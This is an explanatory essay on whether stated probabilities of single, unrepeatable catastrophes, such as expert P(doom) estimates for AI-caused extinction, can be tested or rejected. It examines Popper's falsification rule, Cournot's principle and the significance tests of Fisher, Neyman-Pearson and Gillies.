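# Rules for rejecting probability claims about single, unrepeatable catastrophes

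## What is being tested when someone states a probability of catastrophe

A stated probability of catastrophe is a number that someone gives for one disastrous event, such as a 10% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction by 2100. For AI catastrophes, the number is usually called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of the practice, traces the term to an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning well. By October 2026 it was "suddenly mainstream", the economics columnist Tim Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)*. The numbers also influence spending. According to the Cosmos essay, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, used subjective probabilities to weigh that risk against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare.

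Anyone who relies on a stated probability of catastrophe has reason to ask how it could turn out to be wrong. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the best-known account of how scientific claims turn out to be wrong, and it works most simply for claims that don't involve probability.

### What it takes to contradict a claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible report of an observation would logically contradict it. For example, one black swan refutes "All swans are white", but a thousand white swans do not prove it, because the next swan may be black. The claim means the same as "there is no swan that is not white", and finding one such swan is enough to refute it. Laws of physics can also take this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine".

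Popper used the term "basic statement" for the kind of report that can refute a theory, a singular report that an observable event occurred at a given place and time, such as "There was a black swan on this lake at noon." A basic statement must assert that some particular thing exists, and other people must be able to check it by observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "There is a raven in space-time region k" as an example, and excludes "there are no ravens in space-time region k" because it doesn't assert that any particular thing exists.

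Logic alone does not settle whether a claim has been refuted, however. The black swan may be a white one covered in oil, and any check on the report rests on further reports that could also be questioned. Popper answered that testing stops where researchers agree to accept a basic statement, much as a jury agrees on a verdict that a later court may overturn. Even the simplest refutation therefore involves a convention. Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" when discussing psychoanalysis, whose adherents could, in his view, explain any human behaviour once it had happened.

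If a coin lands tails, the result does not contradict the claim "this coin has a 50% chance of heads", because the claim allows for tails. Ten tails in a row would be improbable, at one chance in 1,024, but every other sequence of ten tosses is equally improbable, and one of them has to occur. A longer run of tails makes the claim look less plausible but never contradicts it. Popper conceded this, but still proposed a convention for rejecting probability statements.

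### Three readings of a probability

"50%" can mean different things. On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion in a long series of similar cases, called the reference class. For example, a fair die has a 1/6 probability of showing a six because, over many rolls, about one in six is a six. On the propensity reading, which Popper came to defend, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. Here the set-up is the die and the way it is thrown, and the tendency is present in each single throw. On the credence reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Two people can hold different credences in the same event without either making a logical mistake, as long as each person's credences are consistent with one another.

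Philosophers dispute which of these readings makes sense for an event that happens only once. People who state a P(doom) are primarily reporting credences, and a credence doesn't show how much its holder knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides you have seen are stars, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But you know of only one star among the six sides, which supports a confidence of 1/6, and as many as four sides could be stars, so the highest plausible chance is 4/6.

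The roll of this die is random, but much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the other sides show, and Lohn argues that such ignorance dominates in the case of AI catastrophe. One person who says 25% may have complete evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and three quarters against. Another may have almost none, say 0.1% of full certainty for catastrophe and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% unknown. Both say 25% because the ratio is one to three in each case, but Lohn points out that the two assertions are different for a policymaker.

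### The numbers in circulation in 2026

Public attention to these figures jumped in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That autumn, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the risk "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a higher number than Hubinger's at a summit in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing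 Humanity* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collect many older estimates by better-known people.

| Who | Figure | Event | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% | "Doom", undefined | No date | Cosmos Institute |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; far below the chance of nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | No date | Axios |
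| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Death of all humans | 2036 | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | No date | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% (in 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | Axios |
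| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | 2036 | EconoTimes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI-risk writer | About 95–100% | AI wipes out humanity | No date | Cosmos Institute |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | No date | Axios |

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". The definition of the event is as much of a problem as the figures, because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. An estimate with no date is even harder to test, because there is no deadline after which its holder must admit that the event didn't happen.

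Surveys and tournaments at least put the same question to everyone. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2023, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions) gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The Institute then brought together a group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI to debate the risk. Lohn gives their estimates as 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference, but describes the event as existential catastrophe in one place and as extinction by 2100 in another. A summary of the project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, uses the term existential catastrophe, which commonly also covers permanent ruin short of extinction, and puts the gap at roughly 20 percentage points. Neither group moved much towards the other. But when they were asked whether AI would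 do humanity a broader kind of severe harm within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI is therefore about what will happen this century, and much of it disappears when the question covers a wider event and a longer period.

The newest expert figures are for yet another event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel between May and June 2026. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. These do not update the superforecasters' 0.38%, which was for extinction. They are also conditional, so if progress turns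 out slow, the outcome will not test the figures for rapid progress.

A second recent study, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They gave a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). On this wording, the prediction could come true if AI gained those capabilities but nobody died.

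The longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers at large has rounds from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### Single, unrepeatable and terminal

Critics often say that nobody can test these probabilities because the event is "one-off". That term conflates three features that cause different problems.

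An event is single if the claim is about one particular event rather than a kind of event that recurs. The next toss of a coin is single in this sense, and so is rain on a particular day next August. Singleness alone does not make a claim much harder to test, because you can toss the coin again in the same way.

An event is unrepeatable if nobody can recreate the same conditions. Suppose a forecaster gave one candidate a 70% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. That election was a single event, and it was unrepeatable because no one can restore the candidates, voters and news of that autumn and hold the vote a hundred times to see whether the candidate wins about seventy of them. But officials counted the votes, the losing side could demand a recount, and the public soon knew who had won.

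An event is terminal if it leaves nobody able to record it or to go on testing. Human extinction is terminal, and it would leave nobody to meet Popper's requirement that other people be able to check a basic statement. Most of what people call catastrophe is not terminal. If a tenth of humanity died within five years, the survivors could count the dead and look up who had predicted it. Loss of human control is harder to classify, since people might survive it and know what had happened but have no power to investigate anything.

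Hubinger's and Turner's figures and the superforecasters' 0.38% are for a terminal event. The 2026 panel's figures are for an event that would also be single and unrepeatable but would leave billions of witnesses. Amodei's 25% could refer to either kind of event, depending on what he meant by "really, really badly".

The Cosmos Institute essay objects that no outcome could contradict any of these estimates. If someone's P(doom) is 30%, they can say that a good outcome was the 70% and that a catastrophe, if anyone survives to observe it, was the 30%. The same objection applies to the election forecast, tomorrow's chance of rain and the next coin toss, since a single outcome cannot logically contradict any of them. People still give up claims about coins using a rejection rule, which is a convention, fixed in advance, for which outcomes will count as refuting a probability statement. Is there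 such a rule for catastrophe, under which some observation would oblige us to give up one of these estimates?

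## Popper's argument and his rule

Popper proposed a rule of this kind in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the English edition of a book he had published in German in 1934. He needed the rule to save his view that falsifiability makes a claim scientific. Physics makes many claims about probability, and physicists regularly test them and drop the ones that fail. But if no observation can contradict a probability claim, then either that part of physics is not science or Popper's view is wrong. He admitted that this problem looked like "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method".

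### Why no run of outcomes contradicts a probability

Popper argued from the frequency reading of claims such as "this coin has a 50% chance of heads". If that claim is true, every finite series of tosses has some chance of occurring, even twenty heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. People only observe finite series, so the claim is consistent with whatever they observe. It also implies that twenty heads in a row will almost certainly turn up if the tossing goes on long enough.

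Popper argued that getting such a run ten times in an afternoon would not contradict the claim either. Together, the ten runs of twenty heads would be "nothing but one occurrence of an even longer" and stranger run, which again has a probability above zero. Only an infinite series could contradict the claim, and nobody can observe one.

The argument applies to every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so no outcome can logically contradict either Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% probability of doom or Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10%.

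Popper also worked out some consequences that probability statements have for observation. If a coin has a 50% chance of heads, there will be a head somewhere in the series and a tail somewhere, and after any toss you pick, another head will come eventually. But these predictions set no limit on how many tosses that will take. Two heads in a row would refute "every head is followed immediately by a tail", but no number of tosses can refute "every head is followed by a tail sooner or later", because the tail could still come. So observations can fit a probability statement well or badly, but they can't contradict it.

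### Gravity as a run of luck

Popper used the law of gravity to show what happens if we accept that probability statements are unfalsifiable and go on using them without restriction. Suppose there is no such law and small particles move entirely at random. For some period, in some region of space, all the particles might happen to move as the law requires. The probability of this is tiny but above zero, so we can calculate how long the universe would have to last for such a period to become almost certain. If we assume the universe does last that long, we can "explain" every observation of gravity as chance, by saying that we happen to live in one of those periods.

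The same recipe would explain objects falling upwards, if they ever did. Popper called such speculation metaphysical because people can engage in it whatever they observe. He thought that metaphysical ideas had sometimes helped science greatly, but that this one was useless, and he had expected everyone to see that. In a later note he complained that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had used the same reasoning in 1928 to argue that a run-down universe is almost certain to wind itself up again by accident, given enough time. A forecaster who blames every surprise on bad luck is using the recipe on a smaller scale.

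### The rule and its three quantities

Popper's remedy was to restrict how people may use probability statements. He proposed that scientists decide "never to explain physical effects, i.e. reproducible regularities, as accumulations of accidents". A physical effect is a result that anyone can reproduce by carrying out the right experiment in the prescribed way. Popper called a result an "occult effect" if its discoverer can't tell others how to reproduce it, and he thought no serious physicist would publish one as a discovery. The physicist Dayton Miller came close to doing so with his work at Mount Wilson between 1921 and 1926. He got a positive result from an experiment of Albert Michelson's that had previously given negative results, including when Miller himself had repeated it. Later tests were negative again, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error.

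To apply the rule, scientists have to decide when a result is too improbable to put down to accident. That decision involves three quantities:

- n is the number of random events that contribute to the result.
- δ is the tolerated deviation, meaning how far the observed frequency may lie from the stated probability.
- ε is the probability that the frequency will lie further away than δ even though the statement is true. This is the probability that scientists decide to neglect.

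For a given probability statement, any two of these three quantities determine the third. In physics the measuring technique fixes δ, because nobody can detect a deviation smaller than the error of measurement. The remaining question is how small ε must be before scientists may neglect it.

Any particular value of ε, such as one in a thousand or one in a million, looks arbitrary. Popper imagined a physicist replying that the choice of ε hardly matters because n is so large. For example, in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads will differ from one half by more than 0.02 with a probability of about 6 in 100,000, and by more than 0.03 with a probability of about 2 in a billion. The second probability is about 30,000 times smaller than the first, but two people who used these probabilities as their values of ε would disagree only about results between 5,200 and 5,300 heads, or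 between 4,700 and 4,800. A result of 6,000 heads would be outside both boundaries.

The boundaries move closer together as n grows. The figures below use the normal curve, which is only a rough approximation for 100 tosses.

| Number of tosses (n) | Deviation (δ) if ε is about 6 in 100,000 | Deviation (δ) if ε is about 2 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
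| 10²⁰ | 0.0000000002 | 0.0000000003 |

The last row has about as many tosses as there are molecules in a few cubic centimetres of air. Popper's main example was the pressure of a gas, which results from the collisions of at least that many molecules. No pressure gauge could detect the difference between the two boundaries at that scale. With 100 tosses they are ten percentage points apart, and for a single event the verdict depends entirely on ε. Popper's answer to the charge of arbitrariness therefore works only when n is very large.

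### Only deviations that recur

The rule allows improbable results, but it forbids treating a reproducible effect as an accident. Suppose that 10,000 tosses of a coin give 5,400 heads. That is surprising for a fair coin, but it could be an accident. If the next 10,000 tosses also give about 5,400 heads, and other people get the same result with the coin, the effect is reproducible. The rule then requires them to give up the claim that the chance of heads is 50%, even though they could still save it by treating all the tosses as one enormous accident.

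Popper expected deviations, because they are typical of random series. His rule excludes only systematic deviations that people can predict and reproduce, such as those that always go in the same direction.

Popper's rule also applies where the fluctuations are large enough to see. In Brownian movement, tiny particles suspended in a liquid jitter as molecules strike them. Anyone with a suitable microscope can observe this, so the jitter is a reproducible effect, and physicists can test a statement about its usual size. Under the rule, they would have to reject that statement if they could reproduce much larger fluctuations, or long series of fluctuations in one direction.

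### The physicist who saw it once

Popper then considered an extreme fluctuation that happens once. For example, the molecules of a gas might all gather for a moment in one part of their container. Even with only 100 molecules, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰. Popper did not deny that this could happen, but a physicist who saw it could not reproduce it to rule out a mistake, and so "would never be able to decide what had really happened".

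The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to reject a probability claim after a single improbable event. The 2026 expert panel's median forecast was that, if AI progress is slow, there is a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If progress were slow and the catastrophe happened in 2029, many survivors would conclude that 0.08% had been far too low. Popper's rule would not require that conclusion, because nobody could rerun the preceding years to see whether the catastrophe recurred.

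The physicist's difficulty was partly doubt about the observation, and billions of witnesses would remove that doubt. Popper allowed that other evidence can replace repetition. When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often people must actually reproduce an effect before it counts as reproducible, he answered "in some cases not even once". His example was a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which would refute "All ravens are black". A sceptic who arrives after the ravens have died can still question witnesses and examine documents. Survivors could establish in the same way that the catastrophe had happened.

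However, people who accept that the white ravens existed must reject "All ravens are black", whereas the 0.08% figure may still have been right even if they accept that the catastrophe happened. Under Popper's rule, they could reject the figure only if a deviation recurred, and no amount of testimony about one event can show that.

In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, imagined that every Briton who died between 1950 and 1960 had died of lung cancer. He wrote that if this were only an event of minute probability, it would have "macabre entertainment value, but no scientific value". He argued that a scientific claim should aim to express a causal connection, here between being British and dying of lung cancer. After a real disaster, investigators could test claims about its causes even though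 they could not use Popper's rule to judge a probability stated beforehand.

### Popper's later notes

In the notes and appendices that he added for the 1959 edition, Popper moved from a simple boundary to a measure of how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests, which he called its degree of corroboration. In most important cases it is close to a simpler quantity, E:

E = (P(e given h) − P(e)) / (P(e given h) + P(e))

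Here h is the hypothesis, such as "this coin has a 50% chance of heads", and e is a report of an observed frequency. P(e given h) is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the probability of the report without assuming the hypothesis. Popper set it at 2δ, the width of the range that the report allows. A vague report therefore has a high P(e) and gives the hypothesis little support. E runs from −1, when the hypothesis rules out the report, to nearly 1, when the hypothesis makes a very precise report almost certain.

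Suppose the frequency of heads in a million tosses is within 0.00135 of one half. A fair coin would do this with probability 0.9930, and P(e) is only 0.0027, so E is 0.9946. A report that the frequency in 100 tosses was within 0.135 of one half is just as probable for a fair coin but much less precise, so its E is only about 0.57. (Popper printed 0.7606, apparently because he forgot to double δ.) If the frequency in the million tosses were instead within 0.00135 of 0.51, E would be almost exactly −1, because a fair coin would hardly ever produce that result.

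E also deals with the puzzle that ten tails in a row is no less probable than any other sequence of ten. Popper agreed that this makes a complete record of the tosses useless as evidence. People have to test the hypothesis against a statistical summary of the record, such as the proportion of heads.

Popper suggested that scientists could decide to treat a negative degree of corroboration as a falsification, but he restricted this to large n. He called it a special case of his original rule, so it did not extend the rule to single events. He also required the evidence to come from sincere attempts to overthrow the hypothesis, because statistics that favour a hypothesis are easy to select. Elsewhere in the notes he conceded that how closely observations must fit a probability statement is a matter of degree, and that determining the degree is a main problem of mathematical statistics. In 1972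 he added a reference to a new paper by the philosopher Donald Gillies, "A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements", calling it "a most important contribution".

### Rejection as a decision

Lakatos gave the name "methodological falsificationism" to the view that people refute theories partly by decision. He contrasted it with dogmatic falsificationism, the view that hard facts can prove a theory false. A dogmatic falsificationist has to expel all probabilistic theories from science, because no finite sample can disprove them. A methodological falsificationist can keep them, at the price of a further decision. Lakatos listed five types of decision:

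1. Which kinds of singular statement count as basic, given the techniques that observers have for checking them.
2. Which of those basic statements to accept.
3. Which rejection rules to adopt, so that statistical evidence can count as inconsistent with a probabilistic theory.
4. Whether a failed prediction counts against the theory itself, or only against the assumption that nothing else interfered.
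5. Whether to reject a theory that no observation could contradict when it clashes with a well-tested one.

For the rejection rules, Lakatos cited Popper's section on probability in physics. He added that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach to statistical testing "rests completely on methodological falsificationism".

He acknowledged that a theory scientists have "falsified" in this sense "may still be true", so they may reject a true theory and keep a false one. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, discussed a case in which something like this happened. The chemist William Prout had proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole numbers. Jean Stas then measured the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.5, which seemed to refute Prout. But Stas's result counted against Prout only if purified chlorine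 contained a single kind of atom. It turned out to be a mixture of two, and Prout's idea eventually prevailed.

People who use a rejection rule for probabilities can at least calculate how often they will reject a true probability claim. If they reject "50%" whenever the proportion of heads in 10,000 tosses differs from one half by more than 0.02, they will wrongly reject a fair coin about 6 times in 100,000. If they require a deviation that large in two separate series, as Popper's demand for reproducibility suggests, the figure falls to about 4 in a billion.

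### Can a convention show that a statement is false?

That last figure is still above zero, which is the basis of the main objection to Popper's rule. The statistician Briggs insists in the blog post *A new cure for insomnia* that "falsified" means shown to be certainly false. By that standard, nobody can falsify a probability statement. Agreeing to call the coin unfair does not make it unfair, and repeating the experiment doesn't help, because it only produces another finite series.

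Popper replied that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced" anywhere in science. A determined defender can always say that the experiment was unreliable, or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves, and defenders of Newton said both against Einstein. People who insist on strict disproof will never learn from experience how wrong they are. Popper compared the rules of scientific method to the rules of chess, which are conventions rather than laws of logic, but he did not think this made them arbitrary. His supreme rule was that no other rule may protect a scientific statement from falsification. He asked people to judge his proposals by how fruitful they were.

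This reply shows that other claims need conventions too, but that probability statements need an additional one. Once people accept a report of a black swan, they have refuted "All swans are white", because the report contradicts it. But they could accept the report of every toss of a coin and still need a rule for when to reject "this coin has a 50% chance of heads".

Popper gave a better answer when he remarked that the rule narrows the concept of probability. The mathematical statement that the chance of heads is 50% allows any finite series of results. On Popper's proposal, physicists who say it also mean that nobody will find a reproducible deviation from 50%. If people establish that the coin gives about 54% heads whenever anyone tosses it 10,000 times, they have contradicted this narrower claim by ordinary logic. The convention is part of what the claim means, and people adopt it before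 they look at the evidence.

However, the narrower claim concerns only what people can reproduce, so it rules out nothing about a catastrophe that can happen only once. Popper wrote that probability statements that are not falsifiable are "metaphysical and without empirical significance", and by that standard Hubinger's figure of over 10% is metaphysical if it describes the world. If it describes Hubinger's own degree of belief, Popper would have accepted it as a psychological hypothesis that others could test by observing Hubinger's behavior. But he held that believing a statement, however strongly, can never justify it, so such a test would not show whether extinction is likely.

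## How statistical rules reject a probability

Popper's rule works only when a deviation recurs. Statisticians and mathematicians have other rules, some of which can reject a probability after a single trial if the tester has made certain choices beforehand. The oldest goes back to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713.

### Cournot's principle

Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. If it does, people who accept the principle reject the probability statement that made it so improbable. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the idea from Bernoulli to the 1950s. Bernoulli treated events of very high probability as "morally certain". In 1843 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot applied the idea to physics. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but Cournot called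 this physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small.

Cournot also made the bolder claim that only this principle connects probability theory with the world. The mathematician Paul Lévy stated this claim most clearly in the 1920s. Mathematicians can derive the whole theory from the notion of equally likely cases, but Lévy held that the resulting probabilities remain subjective until people treat very unlikely events as ones that won't happen. On this view, "this coin has a 50% chance of heads" implies things like "10,000 tosses will not give 5,400 heads", but nothing about the next toss.

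A probability in the middle of the scale therefore has little content by itself. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) quotes the French mathematician Jean Ville, who wrote that such probabilities have "no subjective meaning when taken in isolation". Most figures people give for AI catastrophe, such as 10% or 25%, fall in this middle range.

The principle has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, events of very small probability happen very rarely over repeated trials. In the strong form, such an event will not happen on one particular trial chosen in advance. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, adopted the strong form. He held that if an event has a very small probability, we can be practically certain that it won't happen when its conditions occur just once.

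The weak form alone is not enough to test a coin. It implies that the frequency of heads in a long series is usually close to the coin's probability of heads. To conclude anything from a particular series, people must also assume that the usual result occurred this time, which is the strong form. Kolmogorov considered this step reasonable only if there is some reason to think that the particular case "has no special features". The first decades of a new technology might not meet that condition.

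A tester who uses the principle must specify in advance the event and the level below which a probability counts as negligible. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the level for moral certainty at one in 10,000. Émile Borel later proposed stricter levels of one in a million on the human scale, one in 10¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and one in 10⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. An AI catastrophe would not refute the 2026 expert panel's probability of 0.08% even on Borel's human scale, because 0.08% is 800 times the level he set there.

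### Some ticket always wins

Events of tiny probability happen constantly. Any exact record of 20 coin tosses is one, and so is the result of a lottery that draws one winner from a million tickets. For this reason, the principle as usually stated "does not hold water", according to *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016). The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy". *Quantum Measure Theory* (2009) points out that, taken literally, the principle might even exclude everything that could happen, because every complete history of a long series of trials can have a probability below the chosen level.

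Defenders answer that the principle covers only events singled out in advance. If you write down one sequence of 20 tosses before tossing, your chance of getting it is about one in a million. The French state once relied on this distinction when it ran a lottery that drew five numbers from 90, which gives 43,949,268 possible combinations. Shafer recounts that the government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. This was reasonable only while players bet on a small share of the combinations.

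A result that nobody specified in advance can sometimes count against a probability if it is simple to describe. Twenty heads in a row would make almost anyone doubt that the coin was fair, because few sequences can be described so briefly. Suppose there are 20 of them, including all heads, all tails and strict alternation. The chance that a fair coin gives any of the 20 is still only about one in 52,000. A lottery won by the organiser's wife is suspicious for a similar reason. She is one of very few people an observer would have singled out if asked before the draw.

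Naming events in advance is not enough if people name too many. Someone who lists a hundred independent disasters, each with a probability of 1%, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them. That person can't then pick out the disaster that happened and claim that it refutes its 1% probability.

### Fisher's test statistic

In the British statistician R. A. Fisher's tests, rejection depends on how badly a result fits the hypothesis as well as on improbability. The tester first chooses a hypothesis and a test statistic, a numerical summary of the data that ranks possible results by how badly they fit the hypothesis. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result that fits at least as badly as the one observed. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below the rejection level, often 0.05.

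The number of heads is a natural statistic for 20 tosses of a supposedly fair coin. If the coin gives 15 heads, the results that fit at least as badly are 15 or more heads and 5 or fewer. Their total probability, the p-value, is 4.1%, so the tester rejects fairness at the 5% level. With 14 heads, the p-value is 11.5%, so the tester does not reject fairness. A particular sequence with ten heads has the same one-in-a-million probability as any other sequence, but its p-value is 1 because no number of heads fits a fair coin better.

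This answers the lottery objection but moves the difficulty to the choice of statistic. If heads and tails alternate strictly for 20 tosses, the number of heads gives no reason to doubt the coin, but the number of changes from one side to the other gives a p-value of at most about 1 in 260,000. The tester has to choose the statistic before looking at the data, or at least for reasons that don't depend on the data, because a determined critic can find something odd about almost any record.

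Fisher justified rejection by arguing that either a rare chance has occurred or the hypothesis is false. *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* (Sprenger, 2013) discusses this argument as "Fisher's disjunction". Fisher's own example, in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956), was the Pleiades star cluster. He calculated that if about 1,500 bright stars were scattered over the sky at random, the chance of such a tight group was about 1 in 33,000. Nobody can scatter the stars again, so Fisher was willing to reject a hypothesis about an arrangement that occurred only once. However, that arrangement contained the positions of many stars, which is much more information than a single yes-or-no outcome.

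The disjunction is true, but it doesn't show which side to believe. If the lottery is fair, the organiser's neighbour will almost certainly not win. If the neighbour wins, either a rare chance has occurred or the lottery is not fair. Most people would reasonably conclude that it was chance, because they had no particular reason to suspect fraud in the neighbour's favour. Neither the p-value nor the disjunction takes that into account. Spielman (1974), in *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, concluded that Fisher's pattern of reasoning is "far more cogent" than his critics had realised, but that it does not logically support the inferences people draw from it.

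Fisher wrote in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) that no isolated experiment, however significant, is enough to establish a natural phenomenon, because a one-in-a-million chance will occur as often as it should, even if we are surprised that it occurs to us. He wanted a procedure that rarely fails to give a significant result, which is close to Popper's demand for reproducible effects. Fisher's disjunction can therefore justify doubt after a single case, but by his own standard it can't demonstrate anything.

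### Neyman and Pearson's rival hypothesis

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson thought a test also needs a rival hypothesis. Their tester fixes the hypothesis under test, the rival or set of rivals, the rejection level and the rejection region, the set of results that lead to rejection. The tester can make an error by rejecting a true hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. The tester first limits the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, for example to 5%, and then picks, from the regions that meet this limit, the one with the highest probability of rejection if the rival is true. This probability is called the power of the test.

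When there is one definite rival, the best region is simple to construct. Each possible result has a ratio, its probability under the rival divided by its probability under the hypothesis, and the results with the highest ratios go into the region until the limit is reached. Christensen's *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes* compares the main approaches to testing with a small example. Here is another, with invented figures.

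| | Result A | Result B | Result C | Result D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the hypothesis | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability under the rival | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of rival to hypothesis | 0.1 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Suppose the limit is 2%. A tester who looks only for the least probable results will reject the hypothesis after B or C. A tester who follows Neyman and Pearson will reject it after D. Both will reject a true hypothesis 2% of the time. But if the rival is true, the second tester will detect this 60% of the time and the first only 30%.

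In a lottery, a win for ticket 417,302 counts against a fair draw only if the tester had in mind a rival hypothesis under which that ticket was more likely to win. Without one, the win has no bearing on fairness, because a win for any other ticket would have been just as improbable.

In a 1933 passage that *Statistical Theatre* (2018) reproduces, Neyman and Pearson looked for rules of behaviour under which, in the long run, "we shall not be too often wrong". They doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true, and they did not claim that rejecting one showed it was false. Mayo (1992) argued that this emphasis on behaviour misrepresents Pearson, who wanted tests to help people learn what had caused their results, for instance by distinguishing real effects from spurious ones.

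The method gives a clear answer only when the tester knows which rival hypothesis to consider. Suppose the tester will reject the claim that a coin is fair after 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, which has a probability of 2.1% if the coin is fair. The test will detect a bias 80% of the time if the coin has an 80% chance of heads, but only about twice in ten million times if it has a 20% chance. A rejection region that covers both high and low counts of heads has to give up some power against each bias. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) notes that with several rivals there is usually no region that is best against all of them. The tester therefore has to favour some rivals over others.

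### Gillies's rule

Gillies, whose paper on the subject Popper praised, wanted a rule that needed no rival. He thought that Neyman and Pearson's theory restricted the possible alternatives artificially, and he used Popper's idea of falsifiability to link probability with experiment. Under his 1971 rule, a tester may regard a hypothesis as falsified if the observed value of a test statistic falls in a rejection region that meets these conditions:

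1. The hypothesis implies a definite probability distribution for the statistic.
2. The total probability of the region, if the hypothesis is true, is below a small limit such as 0.05.
3. Each value in the region is much less probable than the likeliest value of the statistic. The tester sets a limit for this ratio too.

If the statistic is continuous, the third condition compares probability densities, which are the heights of the probability curve at each value.

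The third condition is Gillies's answer to the lottery objection. All tickets are equally likely to win, so none is much less probable than the most likely ticket, and no draw can refute the claim that the lottery is fair. The same is true of exact sequences of fair coin tosses. Even the total number of heads can be improbable without suggesting that the coin is unfair. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the most likely number of heads is 500,000, but its probability is only about 0.08%.

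With 20 tosses, the region of 5 or fewer heads and 15 or more heads has a total probability of 4.1%. The most probable results in the region, 5 heads and 15 heads, are each about a twelfth as probable as 10 heads. The region therefore meets the conditions if the tester has set the limits at 5% for the total probability and one tenth for the ratio. None of the conditions requires repetition, so the rule can apply to a single trial. An event with a stated probability of 1% is 99 times less likely to happen than not, and if it happens, the tester may reject the 1%.

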